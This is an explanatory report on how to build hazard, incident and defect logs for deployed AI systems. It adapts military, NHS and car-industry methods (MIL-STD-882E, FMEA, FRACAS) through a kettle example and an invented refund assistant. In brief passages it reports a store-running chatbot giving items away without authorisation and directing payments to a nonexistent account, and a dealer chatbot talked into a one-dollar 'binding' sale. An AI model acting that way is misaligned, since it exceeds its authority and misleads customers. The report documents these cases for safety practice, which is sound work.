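# Structuring incident and hazard logs for deployed AI systems

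## Incidents, hazards and the logs that record them

An incident log records what has gone wrong with a system in use, while a hazard log records what could go wrong and what the people responsible are doing about it. Both come from safety engineering, where makers of aircraft, military equipment and hospital software must know how their products can hurt someone and be able to show that they know.

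Aviation is the usual model for incident logs. *Defining an "AI Incident"*, by the editors of the AI Incident Database (a public catalogue of harms involving AI), attributes much of air travel's growing safety to a shared archive of past accidents and incidents. It reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen by a factor of 81 since 1970. Better equipment and training produced that fall, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of record-keeping alone, but engineers learned from the records what to improve.

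Organisations that deploy AI systems need something similar, because testing before release does not catch everything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points to emergent behaviour, deliberate attacks and unplanned uses as sources of failures that appear only after deployment. Someone has to record those failures in a form that others can use later.

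### The basic terms

An electric kettle with a hinged lid, held shut by a latch, is enough to explain the vocabulary.

*Harm* is the injury or loss itself, here a scalded hand. A *hazard* is a condition or behaviour of the system that could lead to harm, here a lid that can swing open while somebody is pouring. The hazard exists even if nobody is ever hurt. A *cause* is whatever brings the hazard about, such as limescale that keeps the latch from closing or an owner who doesn't press the lid fully shut. A *defect* is a way the product differs from what its maker intended, such as a batch of latches made a millimetre too short.

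A *failure* is an event in which something stops doing what it should, such as the latch opening in the middle of a pour. If the water lands on the worktop where a hand was resting a second earlier, that is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If it lands on the hand, that is an *incident*, an event in which the system caused or contributed to harm. A *safeguard* is any measure that prevents a hazard from causing harm or limits the harm. The latch, the guard around the handle and the warning in the manual are all safeguards, though few people would trust them equally.

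A defect often leads to a failure and the failure to an incident, but an incident can also happen without either. Suppose a child pulls the cord of a kettle and the kettle tips over, causing a burn. The hazard was boiling water on the end of a reachable cord, and every part of the kettle worked as its designer intended. A defect can also exist without causing a failure, as when a latch that is too short holds for ten years.

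The meaning of "incident" varies between fields. In aviation, an "accident" involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an "incident" is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident. If the fire burns the crew before they put it out, it is an accident. This report uses "incident" only for events that cause harm, and calls events that almost did "near misses."

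### Three logs

A kettle maker of any size will have three lists, probably in three departments.

| | Hazard log | Incident log | Defect log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | What could happen | What did happen, near misses included | What somebody found wrong, and the repair |
| Who writes it | A safety engineer or administrator, using what designers and operators supply | Support staff, operators and investigators, often starting from a complaint | Developers, testers and repair technicians |
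| When | From the first design work until the product retires | As soon as possible after an event | When a test, an inspection or a complaint exposes a fault |
| Decision it serves | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable or the product needs another safeguard | What to do now for the people affected, and what to change so that it does not happen again | What to repair first, and whether a version is fit to release |
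| Kettle entry | Lid may open during pouring | Customer scalded left hand while pouring | Latch short on one batch; mould corrected |

The hazard log is the least familiar of the three outside safety engineering. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure for military projects, has the project team start the log at the earliest stage and keep it current for the life of the system. Only one administrator can add, edit or close entries, but everyone can read them. Control of the log can pass from the main contractor, which is likely to need it most during development, to the ministry's own team, which may be better placed to keep it once the equipment is in service. The log must cover conceivable accidents as well as those that have already happened.

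Incident logs have more contributors than hazard logs, because the people who notice incidents are rarely the people who built the system. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says a health IT product needs a safety incident log throughout its life, and asks care providers to report incidents to the manufacturer, the commissioner and a national reporting service. Human reports are still needed when monitoring is automated. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents.

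Software teams call the defect log a bug tracker. It is usually the best maintained of the three logs because developers work from it every day.

If the rating, the complaints and the faulty batch are recorded in separate files, each department can do its job as it sees it and still leave the kettle hazard unresolved. The safety engineer has rated the lid opening as a remote possibility because of the latch. Customer service has received a dozen scald complaints and paid each customer. The factory found the short latches, corrected the mould and closed the ticket. Thousands of kettles with short latches are still in people's kitchens, but nobody has the information to see this. The safety engineer doesn't see the evidence against the rating, and customer service can't tell an old problem from a new one. The factory assumed that correcting the mould had dealt with the hazard.

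The UK Ministry of Defence tries to prevent this by requiring an update to the hazard log whenever a relevant incident occurs, including during testing. Where capacity and resources allow, it also wants defect, breakdown and incident reports embedded in the hazard log or cross-referenced from it. But it warns in the same procedure that a badly structured log can become so overloaded that it obscures the hazards it should track. The three logs can therefore stay separate, as long as somebody maintains the links between them.

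Recent proposals for AI have mostly drawn on the hazard log, and mostly on its early stages. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a disclosure document for AI systems that includes a hazard log. The log is a structured list of potential harms that developers find before deployment through red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), threat modelling and ethical review, along with a probability score and a description of the safeguards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for the most advanced models, finds AI developers in some ways well placed to keep hazard logs, since they already publish test results and system cards that describe risks and mitigations. That seems a little generous, because a system card mostly describes a model around the time of its release, whereas a hazard log in the military sense has to change when something happens in the field.

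### What counts as an AI incident

In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk at a US government workshop, Sean McGregor, who works on the AI Incident Database, explained why the alternatives to the word "incident" were rejected. "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" leave out intentional harm. "Vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" are not events, and "recalls" and "crashes" are too specific. The vagueness of "incident" was part of its appeal, but the word left open whether anything bad must have happened.

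The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, says yes. In the paper that sets out its definitions, Perset and Aranda (2024), *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

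- injury or harm to people's health, psychological harm included;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, which takes in financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation.

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident, and it explicitly includes near misses. This is broader than the engineer's definition because it covers both a dangerous condition, such as the short latch, and a near miss, such as the splash that just missed the hand.

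The AI Incident Database distinguishes incidents from hazards differently. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. The harm need only be alleged because the editors record public claims without ruling on each one. An AI system is implicated if the harm would probably not have occurred in much the same way without it. Harm that has yet to occur or be detected is an "issue", a category close to the OECD's hazard. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) said in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that they would harmonise the two, but the October 2026 guide still uses "issue".

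An event counts as near harm only if the system helped start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something independent of the system stopped it. For example, it is near harm when a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. It usually isn't near harm when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

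Paeth and colleagues give Incident 8 in the AI Incident Database, in which self-driving Uber cars ran red lights, as a typical case of near harm. Other circumstances on the road prevented a collision. The database classifies the event as an incident, but under the OECD's definitions it is a near miss and therefore a hazard. A company that adopts the OECD's definitions and logs only incidents would have no record of its cars running red lights.

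Chatbot cases are harder still to classify, because people can disagree about whether any harm occurred. In late 2023 a user got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a new Tahoe for one dollar and to call the offer legally binding, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 622*. The car was worth over $76,000, according to Upworthy's *Prankster tricks a GM chatbot*; the dealer did not honour the deal, and shut the chatbot down after the story spread. The AI Incident Database lists the dealership as a harmed party. Under the OECD's definition, the case is an incident if a few days of ridicule count as reputational harm, and a hazard if they do not.

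A BMW dealership's chatbot in Toronto made much the same kind of mistake when it offered a customer too much for his car, but the people involved responded differently. The dealership first revoked the offer, then honoured it after press attention. The OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026), an AI-generated entry that does not represent the organisation's official view, describes financial and emotional harm.

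*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025 and chose one that includes near misses. The working draft of an international standard that Garris presented in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* also includes them. Legal definitions of reportable incidents are generally narrower. A company has strong reason to include near misses in its own log, since they reveal the same weaknesses as incidents with much less harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A public catalogue has reasons to be stricter, because it depends on published evidence and would be overwhelmed if every software error counted.

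### The refund assistant

The examples from here on concern an invented system: an assistant that handles refund requests for an online shop. It has these parts:

- a language model that an outside vendor hosts on its own servers, so that the shop can use it but cannot inspect it;
- a system prompt, the standing instructions that the shop writes and the model receives with every conversation;
- a searchable store of the shop's policies, from which the assistant retrieves passages on returns, damage and delivery;
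- two tools, meaning functions that the model can call: one looks up an order, the other issues a refund;
- human approval for any refund above 200 euros.

The shop is invented, but similar problems have occurred in a real one. Anthropic, an AI company, had a chatbot called Claudius run a store for a month. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos* (2025), another AI-generated summary, reports that Claudius lost over $200, gave items away without authorisation and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

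Suppose the refund assistant proposes to return 480 euros for a coffee machine that is past its return period, and the employee who checks the request rejects it. The OECD would call this a hazard. It probably isn't near harm under the AI Incident Database's rules, because Atherton and McGregor count human operators and workflows as possible parts of an AI system, which makes the employee a built-in safeguard that worked. The shop should still log it as a near miss, because an employee in a hurry might approve the next such request, and a similar mistake over a 180-euro lamp would go through unchecked.

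The split between vendor and shop has a precedent in health software. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that one standard covers development and the other covers the care organisations that deploy the product, so both sides have to manage risk. The precedent fits the refund assistant less well when someone has to find the fault. An engineer can take the latch out of a kettle and measure it. But suppose the assistant wrongly refunds the lamp, even though the prompt was clear, the policy store held the right passage and the order tool returned the right date. When somebody reruns the conversation, the assistant refuses the refund. The shop has lost 180 euros and can write up the incident, but it is hard to say what belongs in the defect log or how to repair the assistant. This raises the question of which parts of the older methods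 carry over to such a system.

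## Recording hazards before anything has gone wrong

The hazard log is the easiest of the three logs to carry over to AI, because a team can write most of it before launch and without knowing how the model arrives at its answers. SMP11, the UK Ministry of Defence procedure described above, mostly covers how to run the log. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known to engineers as MIL-STD-882E, gives a more precise list of fields. The fields below come from the 2012 text, although GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists a September 2023 revision as the current issue.

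Hazard tracking will probably outlast the standard. According to NDIA (2023), a defence industry association, a US defence review identified 31 possible replacements for the standard and required any replacement to have ten features, including hazard tracking data.

### What goes into an entry

The Department of Defense requires the record of each hazard to include eight items: the hazard itself, the mishaps it could lead to, the risk assessments, the safeguards identified, the safeguards selected, the status, the verification and the risk acceptance.

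A *mishap* is roughly an incident in which the harm is unintended. One hazard can lead to several mishaps, and several hazards can lead to the same mishap. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore puts accidents in a separate part of the log, with their own reference numbers, and wants reports that show which hazards could lead to which accidents.

The hazard description is the most important field. In a conference talk on hazard tracking titled *MIL-STD-882E*, Thacker (2012) recommended that the description include a source, a mechanism and an outcome. One of his examples is a laceration (outcome) from unprotected skin exposure (mechanism) to a sharp edge (source). For the kettle, the description would be a scalded hand (outcome) because limescale keeps the latch from closing (mechanism) on a lid that can swing open (source).

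The risk assessments come in three kinds. *Initial risk* is the first estimate, which stays fixed as a baseline. *Target risk* is the level the manager plans to reach with safeguards. *Event risk* applies to one configuration of the system during one activity, such as a trial. Thacker's longer list of fields adds *current risk*, which is worth including because the initial and target risks don't show the level of risk now.

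Safeguards take up two fields because a team usually thinks of more than it adopts. If the chosen safeguard later proves too weak, the rejected ones are still on file. The Department of Defense ranks the options from most to least effective:

1. choose a design that removes the hazard;
2. change the design so that harm is less likely or less severe;
3. add a device that interrupts the sequence of events;
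4. add a warning device;
5. rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

It advises against relying on the last option alone for the two most serious categories of harm. The UK Ministry of Defence adds that each safeguard needs an owner, rather than the hazard having a single one, because different people may be responsible for different safeguards, such as a contractor for a design change and a training authority for a change to the course.

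*Verification* records whether the safeguards are in place and whether they work. *Risk acceptance* records who accepted the remaining risk. Under the US standard, the appropriate authority must accept it before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard, and a representative of the users must agree if the risk is in either of the top two levels. In a company, that authority should be someone who would be accountable for the loss, which usually rules out the developer who built the feature.

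Task 106, an optional part of the standard, adds further fields, including the subsystem, the operating mode, the cause (called *causal factor*), the effects, the person responsible for action and a history of every change to the entry. The most useful addition for AI is *applicability*, meaning the versions of hardware or software that the entry covers, because a vendor can replace a hosted model without the shop changing anything. The shop's test results may then be for a model that no longer runs.

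### Rating the risk

The Department of Defense defines risk as a combination of severity and probability. Its most severe category, Catastrophic, covers a death or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical harm includes a permanent partial disability or a loss of at least $1 million, and Marginal harm includes an injury that causes a lost workday or a loss of at least $100,000. Anything smaller is Negligible. The probability levels run from Frequent, for a mishap likely to occur often in the life of an item, down to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. The two ratings form a code such as 3B, and a matrix converts the code into a risk level.

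| Probability | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth probability level, F, is for hazards that no longer exist. No amount of training or warning can earn an F.

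An entry should keep the code as well as the risk level, because an improbable death (1E) and a frequent trivial loss (4A) are both Medium but call for different responses.

An organisation can't simply copy the scale, which classes any loss below $100,000 as Negligible. The refund assistant could send money to strangers every day and the risk would never be rated above Medium. The Department of Defense allows other definitions if they derive from its own and somebody formally approves them. If the shop divides every money threshold by 100 and reads dollars as euros, Marginal harm starts at 1,000 euros, Critical at 10,000 and Catastrophic at 100,000. The shop should settle these thresholds before anyone writes an entry. The UK Ministry of Defence likewise wants the classification scheme and the status definitions in place first.

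Probability is harder to rate. The Department of Defense prefers numerical probabilities to verbal ratings where representative data exist, but it warns that historical data cannot give the probability that a single software function will fail. It instead assesses how much control the software has, from full autonomy to no influence on safety, and combines this with severity to decide how much analysis and testing the software needs.

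By analogy, the refund assistant is autonomous for refunds up to 200 euros, since no employee sees them. If the worst harm is Marginal, the shop has to analyse the requirements and the architecture and test safety in depth, all of which it can do. If the worst harm is Critical, it must also analyse the design and the code, which it cannot do with a model on a vendor's servers. The standard then has the team record the missing work as a High risk, and a manager must either pay for the work or document a case for accepting the risk. That seems a sensible rule for AI, because the log then shows a component that nobody can inspect as a risk instead of leaving the entry blank.

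### Opening, changing and closing entries

A team starts the log once it has defined the system's boundaries and begun to look for hazards. It adds an entry when an analysis reveals a hazard, or when a change in the design, the procedures or the surroundings creates one. Before opening a new entry, the administrator checks whether an existing one covers the hazard. If the hazard belongs to another project, the UK Ministry of Defence has the team pass the information on and record that it did so. The shop can do the same with its vendor.

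The log includes a journal of the entries made, so changes can be traced. If evidence from the field, such as an incident, shows that a hazard is more or less risky than the team believed, the earlier signed acceptance no longer applies and the revised risk needs a new one.

A companion page, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Log*, suggests a status field that distinguishes new entries, entries awaiting confirmation of safeguards, and entries whose risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A risk meets this British test when the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. An entry stays open until somebody confirms that every safeguard is complete, including any operating procedure that is planned but not yet written.

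Administrators close entries but never delete them, and they mark each closed entry "out of scope" or "not considered credible", with the reason. Suppose the shop considers refunds in the wrong currency and closes the entry because it sells only in euros. A year later it opens a Swedish branch. Anyone who searches the log will find the hazard and the assumption that no longer holds. Courts may also want to see the log, and a deleted entry would leave no evidence that anyone had thought about the hazard. The UK Ministry of Defence keeps the whole log after a project ends so that teams on similar projects can consult it.

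### The refund assistant's first entry

In the shop's first design, the refund tool pays into whatever account the model gives it. A refund could therefore go to the wrong person. The complete entry might look like this by launch:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | H-01 |
| Hazard | The assistant can send a refund to someone other than the buyer, because the refund tool accepts any account typed into the chat |
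| Possible incident | A stranger receives the money, and the buyer has to wait for it or argue for it |
| Subsystem and mode | Refund tool and order lookup; live chat, refunds up to 200 euros without human approval |
| Applies to | Refund tool versions 1 and 2, system prompt version 7, vendor's February model |
| Causes | The model accepts an order number as proof of identity; a customer mistypes an account number; the lookup returns another customer's order |
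| Effects | Up to 6,000 euros lost if a fraudster obtains 30 refunds of 200 euros before the monthly accounts reveal it |
| Initial risk | 3B, Serious |
| Event risk | 4C, Low, for a staff trial with a limit of 500 euros on total refunds |
| Target risk | 3D, Medium |
| Safeguards identified | (a) Tool pays only to the original payment method; (b) lookup returns only the logged-in customer's orders; (c) daily limit on refunds without approval; (d) alert to finance when payee and buyer differ; (e) system prompt tells the model to confirm identity |
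| Safeguards selected | (a), owner: payments developer; (b), owner: web team; (e), owner: support manager, as an extra that does not lower the rating |
| Verification | 9 March: tester sent 50 other account numbers to refund tool version 2, which rejected all of them. 11 March: tester requested 50 orders belonging to other customers, and the lookup returned none |
| Current risk | 3D, Medium; employees still pay by hand when a card has expired, and may enter the wrong account |
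| Status | Closed 12 March; reopen if anyone changes the tools, the login or the ways of paying |
| Risk accepted by | Head of operations, 12 March, for refund tool version 2; signed copy in the launch file |
| History | 2 March: opened after design review. 5 March: refund tool version 2 replaced version 1. 12 March: risk accepted, entry closed |

The severity is Marginal. A single wrong refund would be Negligible on the shop's scale, but a mishap can be a series of events, and a fraudster who found the gap would use it again. The initial probability is a judgement because the assistant had no customers yet.

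The shop needs both main safeguards. Paying only to the original payment method stops a stranger from choosing which account receives the money, but if the model looks up the wrong order, the money still goes to the wrong customer. Both safeguards are code outside the model, so a tester can check them like any other code.

The line in the system prompt is a weaker safeguard. A tester can report how often the model followed it in a given number of attempts, but that doesn't guarantee the model will follow it in the next conversation. It belongs with signs and training in the American ranking, so the shop doesn't count it in the rating.

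### Failure mode and effects analysis

The entry above began with a harm that somebody at the shop happened to think of. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team instead lists each component or process step and asks how it could fail. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, dates FMEA to 1949 and reports that Ford brought it into the car industry in the 1970s.

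Each row of the worksheet names a part and its function, a failure mode, the effect, the cause and the measures already in place. The team then gives three ratings from 1 to 10. *Severity* measures how bad the effect is, *occurrence* how often the cause arises, and *detection* how likely the failure is to slip past the checks. A high detection rating is therefore bad news, which newcomers often get backwards. The product of the three ratings is the *risk priority number*, or RPN, which runs from 1 to 1,000. Two rows for the kettle might read:

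| Part and function | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Current measures | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latch: keeps lid shut | Opens during pouring | Badly burned hand | Latch too short | Mould setting; sample measurements | 8 | 3 | 6 | 144 |
| Thermostat: cuts power at boiling point | Cuts power too early | Lukewarm tea | Wrong setting | Setting instructions; sample boiling tests | 4 | 6 | 6 | 144 |

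In the remaining columns, the team enters an action, the person responsible, a due date, what that person did and the new ratings. Severity rarely changes, because a better inspection doesn't cool the water. The AIAG (2020) corrections to the car industry's handbook clarify that if nobody takes action, the priority stays the same.

A rating's meaning also depends on the scale, so a worksheet should name the scale it uses. On one scale in a set of tables from the University of Idaho, a severity of 8 includes a major injury. In Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a severity of 7 or 8 means the customer is very dissatisfied, for example because the product doesn't work.

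The two kettle rows have the same RPN, although one failure puts someone in hospital and the other produces lukewarm tea. Severity halves from 8 to 4 and occurrence doubles from 3 to 6, so the changes cancel out. But the ratings are ranks, and the steps between them are unequal. On one of the Idaho scales, an occurrence of 3 means one case in 25,000 and a 6 means one in 100, so the rating doubles while the frequency rises 250-fold. In a run of 100,000 kettles, that would be 4 short latches and 1,000 faulty thermostats. People can reasonably disagree about how many lukewarm teas are as bad as one burn, but the RPN implies an arbitrary number.

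Engineers knew about this problem, so the older method required them to attend to anything rated 9 or 10 for severity, regardless of its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020). That rule doesn't cover the burn, which has a severity of 8.

In 2019 the American and German car industry associations merged their FMEA manuals into one handbook, which replaced the RPN with tables that give an *action priority* for each combination of ratings (AIAG, 2019). Severity counts most in these tables, then occurrence, then detection. According to Barsalou, a High priority calls for an action or a strong written justification for not taking one, a Medium should have one or the other, and a Low needs neither. Another American standard, SAE International's *J1739* (2021), has since introduced the method too, though Barsalou notes that it still allows the RPN.

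Ratings of 10, 6, 2 and 2, 6, 10 both give an RPN of 120, but the new tables rate the first, a possible death, as High and the second, a barely noticeable flaw, as Low. They don't separate the kettle rows, however. In Barsalou's version of the matrix, 8, 3, 6 and 4, 6, 6 both come out as Medium, so the team must still look at the severity column and decide to deal with the latch first.

Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings to see whether action priority saves work. With a cutoff of 100, a team using the RPN would have acted on 5,141 cases. Action priority rated 3,199 cases High and just over 5,250 either High or Medium, so it saves work only if a company doesn't act on the Mediums. More important for safety, 249 of the High cases had an RPN below 100, so a team using that cutoff would have skipped them. The ratings were artificial, and a real product would produce a different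 mix.

FMEA helps fill a hazard log, since any row whose effect could hurt someone deserves a log entry or a link to one. It cannot replace the log, because Barsalou notes that FMEA neglects failures caused by several events together. FMEA can also miss hazards in which every part works as intended, such as the kettle cord within a child's reach.

### How hazard logs go wrong

Many bad entries are too vague. "Assistant may make mistakes with refunds" is true, but nobody could use it to choose a safeguard, design a test or say when the work is done. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a log of poorly defined hazards becomes very difficult to reorganise once every change needs an audit trail.

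Another common mistake is to enter causes as hazards. AI teams are prone to it because they have familiar names for causes, such as "hallucination", "prompt injection" and "outdated policy documents". None of these has a severity of its own, because the harm depends on what goes wrong as a result. An invented fact in a product description does little harm compared with an invented fact about who placed an order. Splitting a hazard by cause also makes it look less frequent. If five causes each send two refunds a year to the wrong person, the log will have five entries that each describe a rare event, while the shop is misdirecting ten refunds a year.

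Whether something is a cause, a failure mode or an effect depends on where in the chain one looks. A workable rule for the shop is to record the last condition it controls before somebody gets hurt as the hazard, and everything earlier as a cause.

A log can also list the right hazard and still fail to protect anyone. On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe. In his official review, excerpted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, he holds the manufacturer, BAE Systems, substantially responsible for the failure of the safety case, the documented argument that the aircraft was safe to fly.

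BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including H73, the fire hazard at the pipe in question. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had properly completed the task. A count of entries by status would have shown that it hadn't, and anyone about to approve a launch can ask for such a count.

Safeguards that exist only on paper are harder to spot, because the entry looks finished. For this reason the UK Ministry of Defence wants reports to separate safeguards already in place from those still planned or under consideration. Similarly, the handbook's procedure includes confirming that each action was effective, according to the German association's summary, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (VDA QMC, 2023). In the refund assistant's log, "customer must log in" would be little evidence of a working safeguard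 without the test of 11 March.

Some teams stop updating the log at launch, and sometimes the log is hard to find. The safety report in the NHS's *Core Information Standard* refers to a separate spreadsheet containing the full hazard log, but instead of a link it has a reminder to include one "in final version".

The Department of Defense asks for procedures that keep risk managers informed of changes to software, interfaces and users, such as by having them help approve changes. Suppose six months after launch, the shop's marketing team lets customers take refunds as gift-card codes, which the assistant sends to any email address typed into the chat. A refund can again reach a stranger, but H-01 is still marked "Closed". The entry lists new ways of paying as a reason to reopen it, but that helps only if someone in marketing knows the log exists.

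## Reporting, classifying and closing failures

If gift-card refunds start going to strangers, customers' complaints are a reason to reopen H-01. Somebody must also collect the complaints, find out what went wrong and check that the repair works. Reliability engineers call this procedure a *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system*, or FRACAS.

The US Navy set out the procedure in July 1985 in the standard MIL-STD-2155. It had five pages, plus a four-page appendix on adapting it to a particular project, according to the Reliability Analysis Center's *A Primer for DoD Reliability, Maintainability, Safety and Logistics Standards* (1992), a guide for managers of defence programmes. In 1995 the US Department of Defense (DoD) replaced the standard with a handbook, *Failure Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action Taken* (1995). A US Military notice confirmed in July 2019 that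 the handbook was still valid.

### From failure to fix

Suppose a kettle maker is testing a new model on a machine that fills, boils and pours, and one kettle's lid swings open during a pour.

The tester first writes a failure report. The Reliability Analysis Center says the report should give the failed item, the symptoms, the test conditions and how long the item had been running. It should also include a reference number that links all later records of the same failure. The DoD handbook requires standard forms and a check that each report is accurate.

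Next, an engineer *verifies* the failure, either by making it happen again or by finding physical evidence, such as damage or the residue of a leak. The engineer repeats this step as the search narrows. If the lid opens again on the machine, the engineer tests the lid assembly alone, then the latch. Without verification, the team could spend a week taking apart a working latch when the problem was that the machine tilted the kettle too far.

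Teams can easily destroy evidence at this stage. *Failure Review Board Guidance Document* (Hecht, 2011), a guide for US space programmes, gives the example of loosening a bolt without first measuring its tightness, which nobody can measure afterwards. Switching the power off and on, rebooting the software or moving a cable can also make a failure disappear before anyone understands it. The Reliability Analysis Center therefore tells teams to tag failed items and keep them until the analysis is over.

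The analysis may involve electrical tests, X-rays or cutting the part open, along with a search of earlier reports. Hecht warns that a laboratory can usually show how something broke but not why. If the laboratory finds that a bolt snapped in a brittle way, the investigators should then look at the material and the manufacturing process. If the bolt stretched first, they should look for whatever overloaded it.

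Hecht calls the condition immediately responsible for a failure the *direct cause*. The *root cause* is the ultimate cause, whose removal would have prevented the failure. For the kettle, the direct cause might be a latch that is a millimetre too short, and the root cause might be that nobody measures the mould after cleaning it. Replacing the latch is a *remedial action*, which repairs this kettle. Measuring the mould after every cleaning is a *corrective action*, which stops the factory from making more short latches. Introducing the same check for the company's toasters, which have had no such failure, is a *preventive action*.

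The team tests the corrective action on development equipment before putting it into production. If the team decides to do nothing, it records why. It then closes the report, recording the cause, the fix and whether the failure counts in the reliability figures. If nobody can find a fix, the quality engineer and the project engineer may still close the report if they and their managers agree, based mainly on how thorough the investigation was. A later failure can reopen the report.

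The results must also reach the engineers and managers who make decisions about the product, which is why the Reliability Analysis Center calls FRACAS a "closed-loop" system. On a large project they may receive more reports than they can read, so the center suggests a monthly list of the ten most significant failures and the status of each fix.

### Failure review boards

An investigation can stall because nobody involved has the authority to stop a test, pay for a laboratory or reject a convenient explanation. For very expensive or complex systems, the 1985 standard therefore provides for a *failure review board* to oversee the loop. The Reliability Analysis Center expected relatively few programmes to need one.

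Hecht describes a more active board, which directs one investigation at a time instead of reviewing failure statistics. It suits products built in small numbers, such as satellites, because there may never be enough failures to reveal a trend. The chair is a senior engineer whose authority comes from the programme manager or higher up. The other members include the engineer responsible for the failed item, a quality engineer and any specialists needed for the case. Sometimes the customer also has a vote.

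The board approves the investigation plan and any change to it, including any step that would disturb the evidence. It can also reject the investigators' explanation and send them back for more data. If the cause remains unknown and the failure could threaten the mission, a more senior board decides whether to accept the risk. If the programme doesn't carry out a corrective action the board ordered, the board describes the resulting risk and the programme adds it to its risk records. If a company has a hazard log, such a refusal belongs there.

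A small company can do this much less formally. NASA says in a handbook for its Goddard centre that many of the formalities it describes are unnecessary or too burdensome for a typical board. The shop with the refund assistant could have its head of operations, a payments developer and a support manager meet whenever a refund goes to the wrong person. It should write that criterion down in advance, because after an embarrassing failure someone is likely to think a meeting is unnecessary.

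### Part numbers, serial numbers and operating hours

A US military template, *Failure Analysis and Corrective Action Report*, has fields for the failed part's number, serial number, date code and manufacturer, and for the unit's total operating time when it failed. It also has fields for the failure mode and whether the failure was independent or resulted from another failure. Most of what a company can learn from many reports together depends on these fields.

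The part number identifies failures of the same design. Dividing the number of these failures by the total operating hours of all the units, including those that never failed, gives a failure rate. If 50 kettles run for 200 hours each and their thermostats fail four times, the rate is four failures in 10,000 hours, or one every 2,500 hours. The 10,000 hours are the *exposure*, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. The number of failures means little without the exposure, because four failures in 1,000 hours would be ten times that rate.

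The operating time at failure also helps with diagnosis. A thermostat that fails on its first day was probably badly made, while one that fails after ten years has probably worn out.

The serial number identifies a single unit. Suppose one kettle comes back three times with different complaints, and each time a different technician replaces a different part. Each repair looks reasonable by itself. Only someone who sorts the reports by serial number will notice that the same kettle keeps failing and that the technicians may all have missed the cause.

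The reports also let engineers check the predictions in an FMEA worksheet. The kettle team expected four short latches in a run of 100,000. Suppose the maker examines the kettles behind its dozen scald complaints and finds a short latch in every one. Twelve is already three times the prediction, and some owners of kettles with short latches won't have complained. If the date codes show that all twelve came from a single batch of 2,000, the rate in that batch is at least one in 167. The team should raise the latch's occurrence rating, and it can recall 2,000 kettles instead of 100,000.

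Another template, *Failure Summary and Analysis Report*, makes this kind of comparison easier. It specifies a running table of all failures, arranged by subsystem or assembly, with the latest ones marked. Engineers can set it beside the FMEA worksheet and look for rows with too many failures and failures that have no row.

### Classifying software defects

Serial numbers and operating hours are less useful for software, which doesn't wear out and whose copies all contain the same defects. Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues at IBM looked instead at what kinds of defect programmers were fixing. They describe their method, ODC, in *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (1992). "Orthogonal" means that the categories are distinct, so each defect should fit only one.

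The programmer who fixes a defect chooses its *defect type* from a list of eight, based on what the repair changed. The programmer also notes whether something was missing or incorrect. The examples below could come from the ordinary code around the refund assistant.

| Defect type | What the repair concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A significant capability; needs a formal design change | Refund tool cannot refund part of an order |
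| Interface | Communication with other components | Order lookup sends cents, refund tool reads euros |
| Checking | Validation of data before use | Refund tool accepts an amount above the price paid |
| Assignment | A few lines of code, such as a starting value | Approval limit set to 2,000 euros instead of 200 |
| Timing/serialization | Management of shared or real-time resources | Two simultaneous requests produce two refunds |
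| Algorithm | The way a task is carried out, without a design change | Return period miscounted in leap years |
| Build/package/merge | Version control and assembly of the release | Release contains last month's refund tool |
| Documentation | Manuals and maintenance notes | Staff guide gives an old approval limit |

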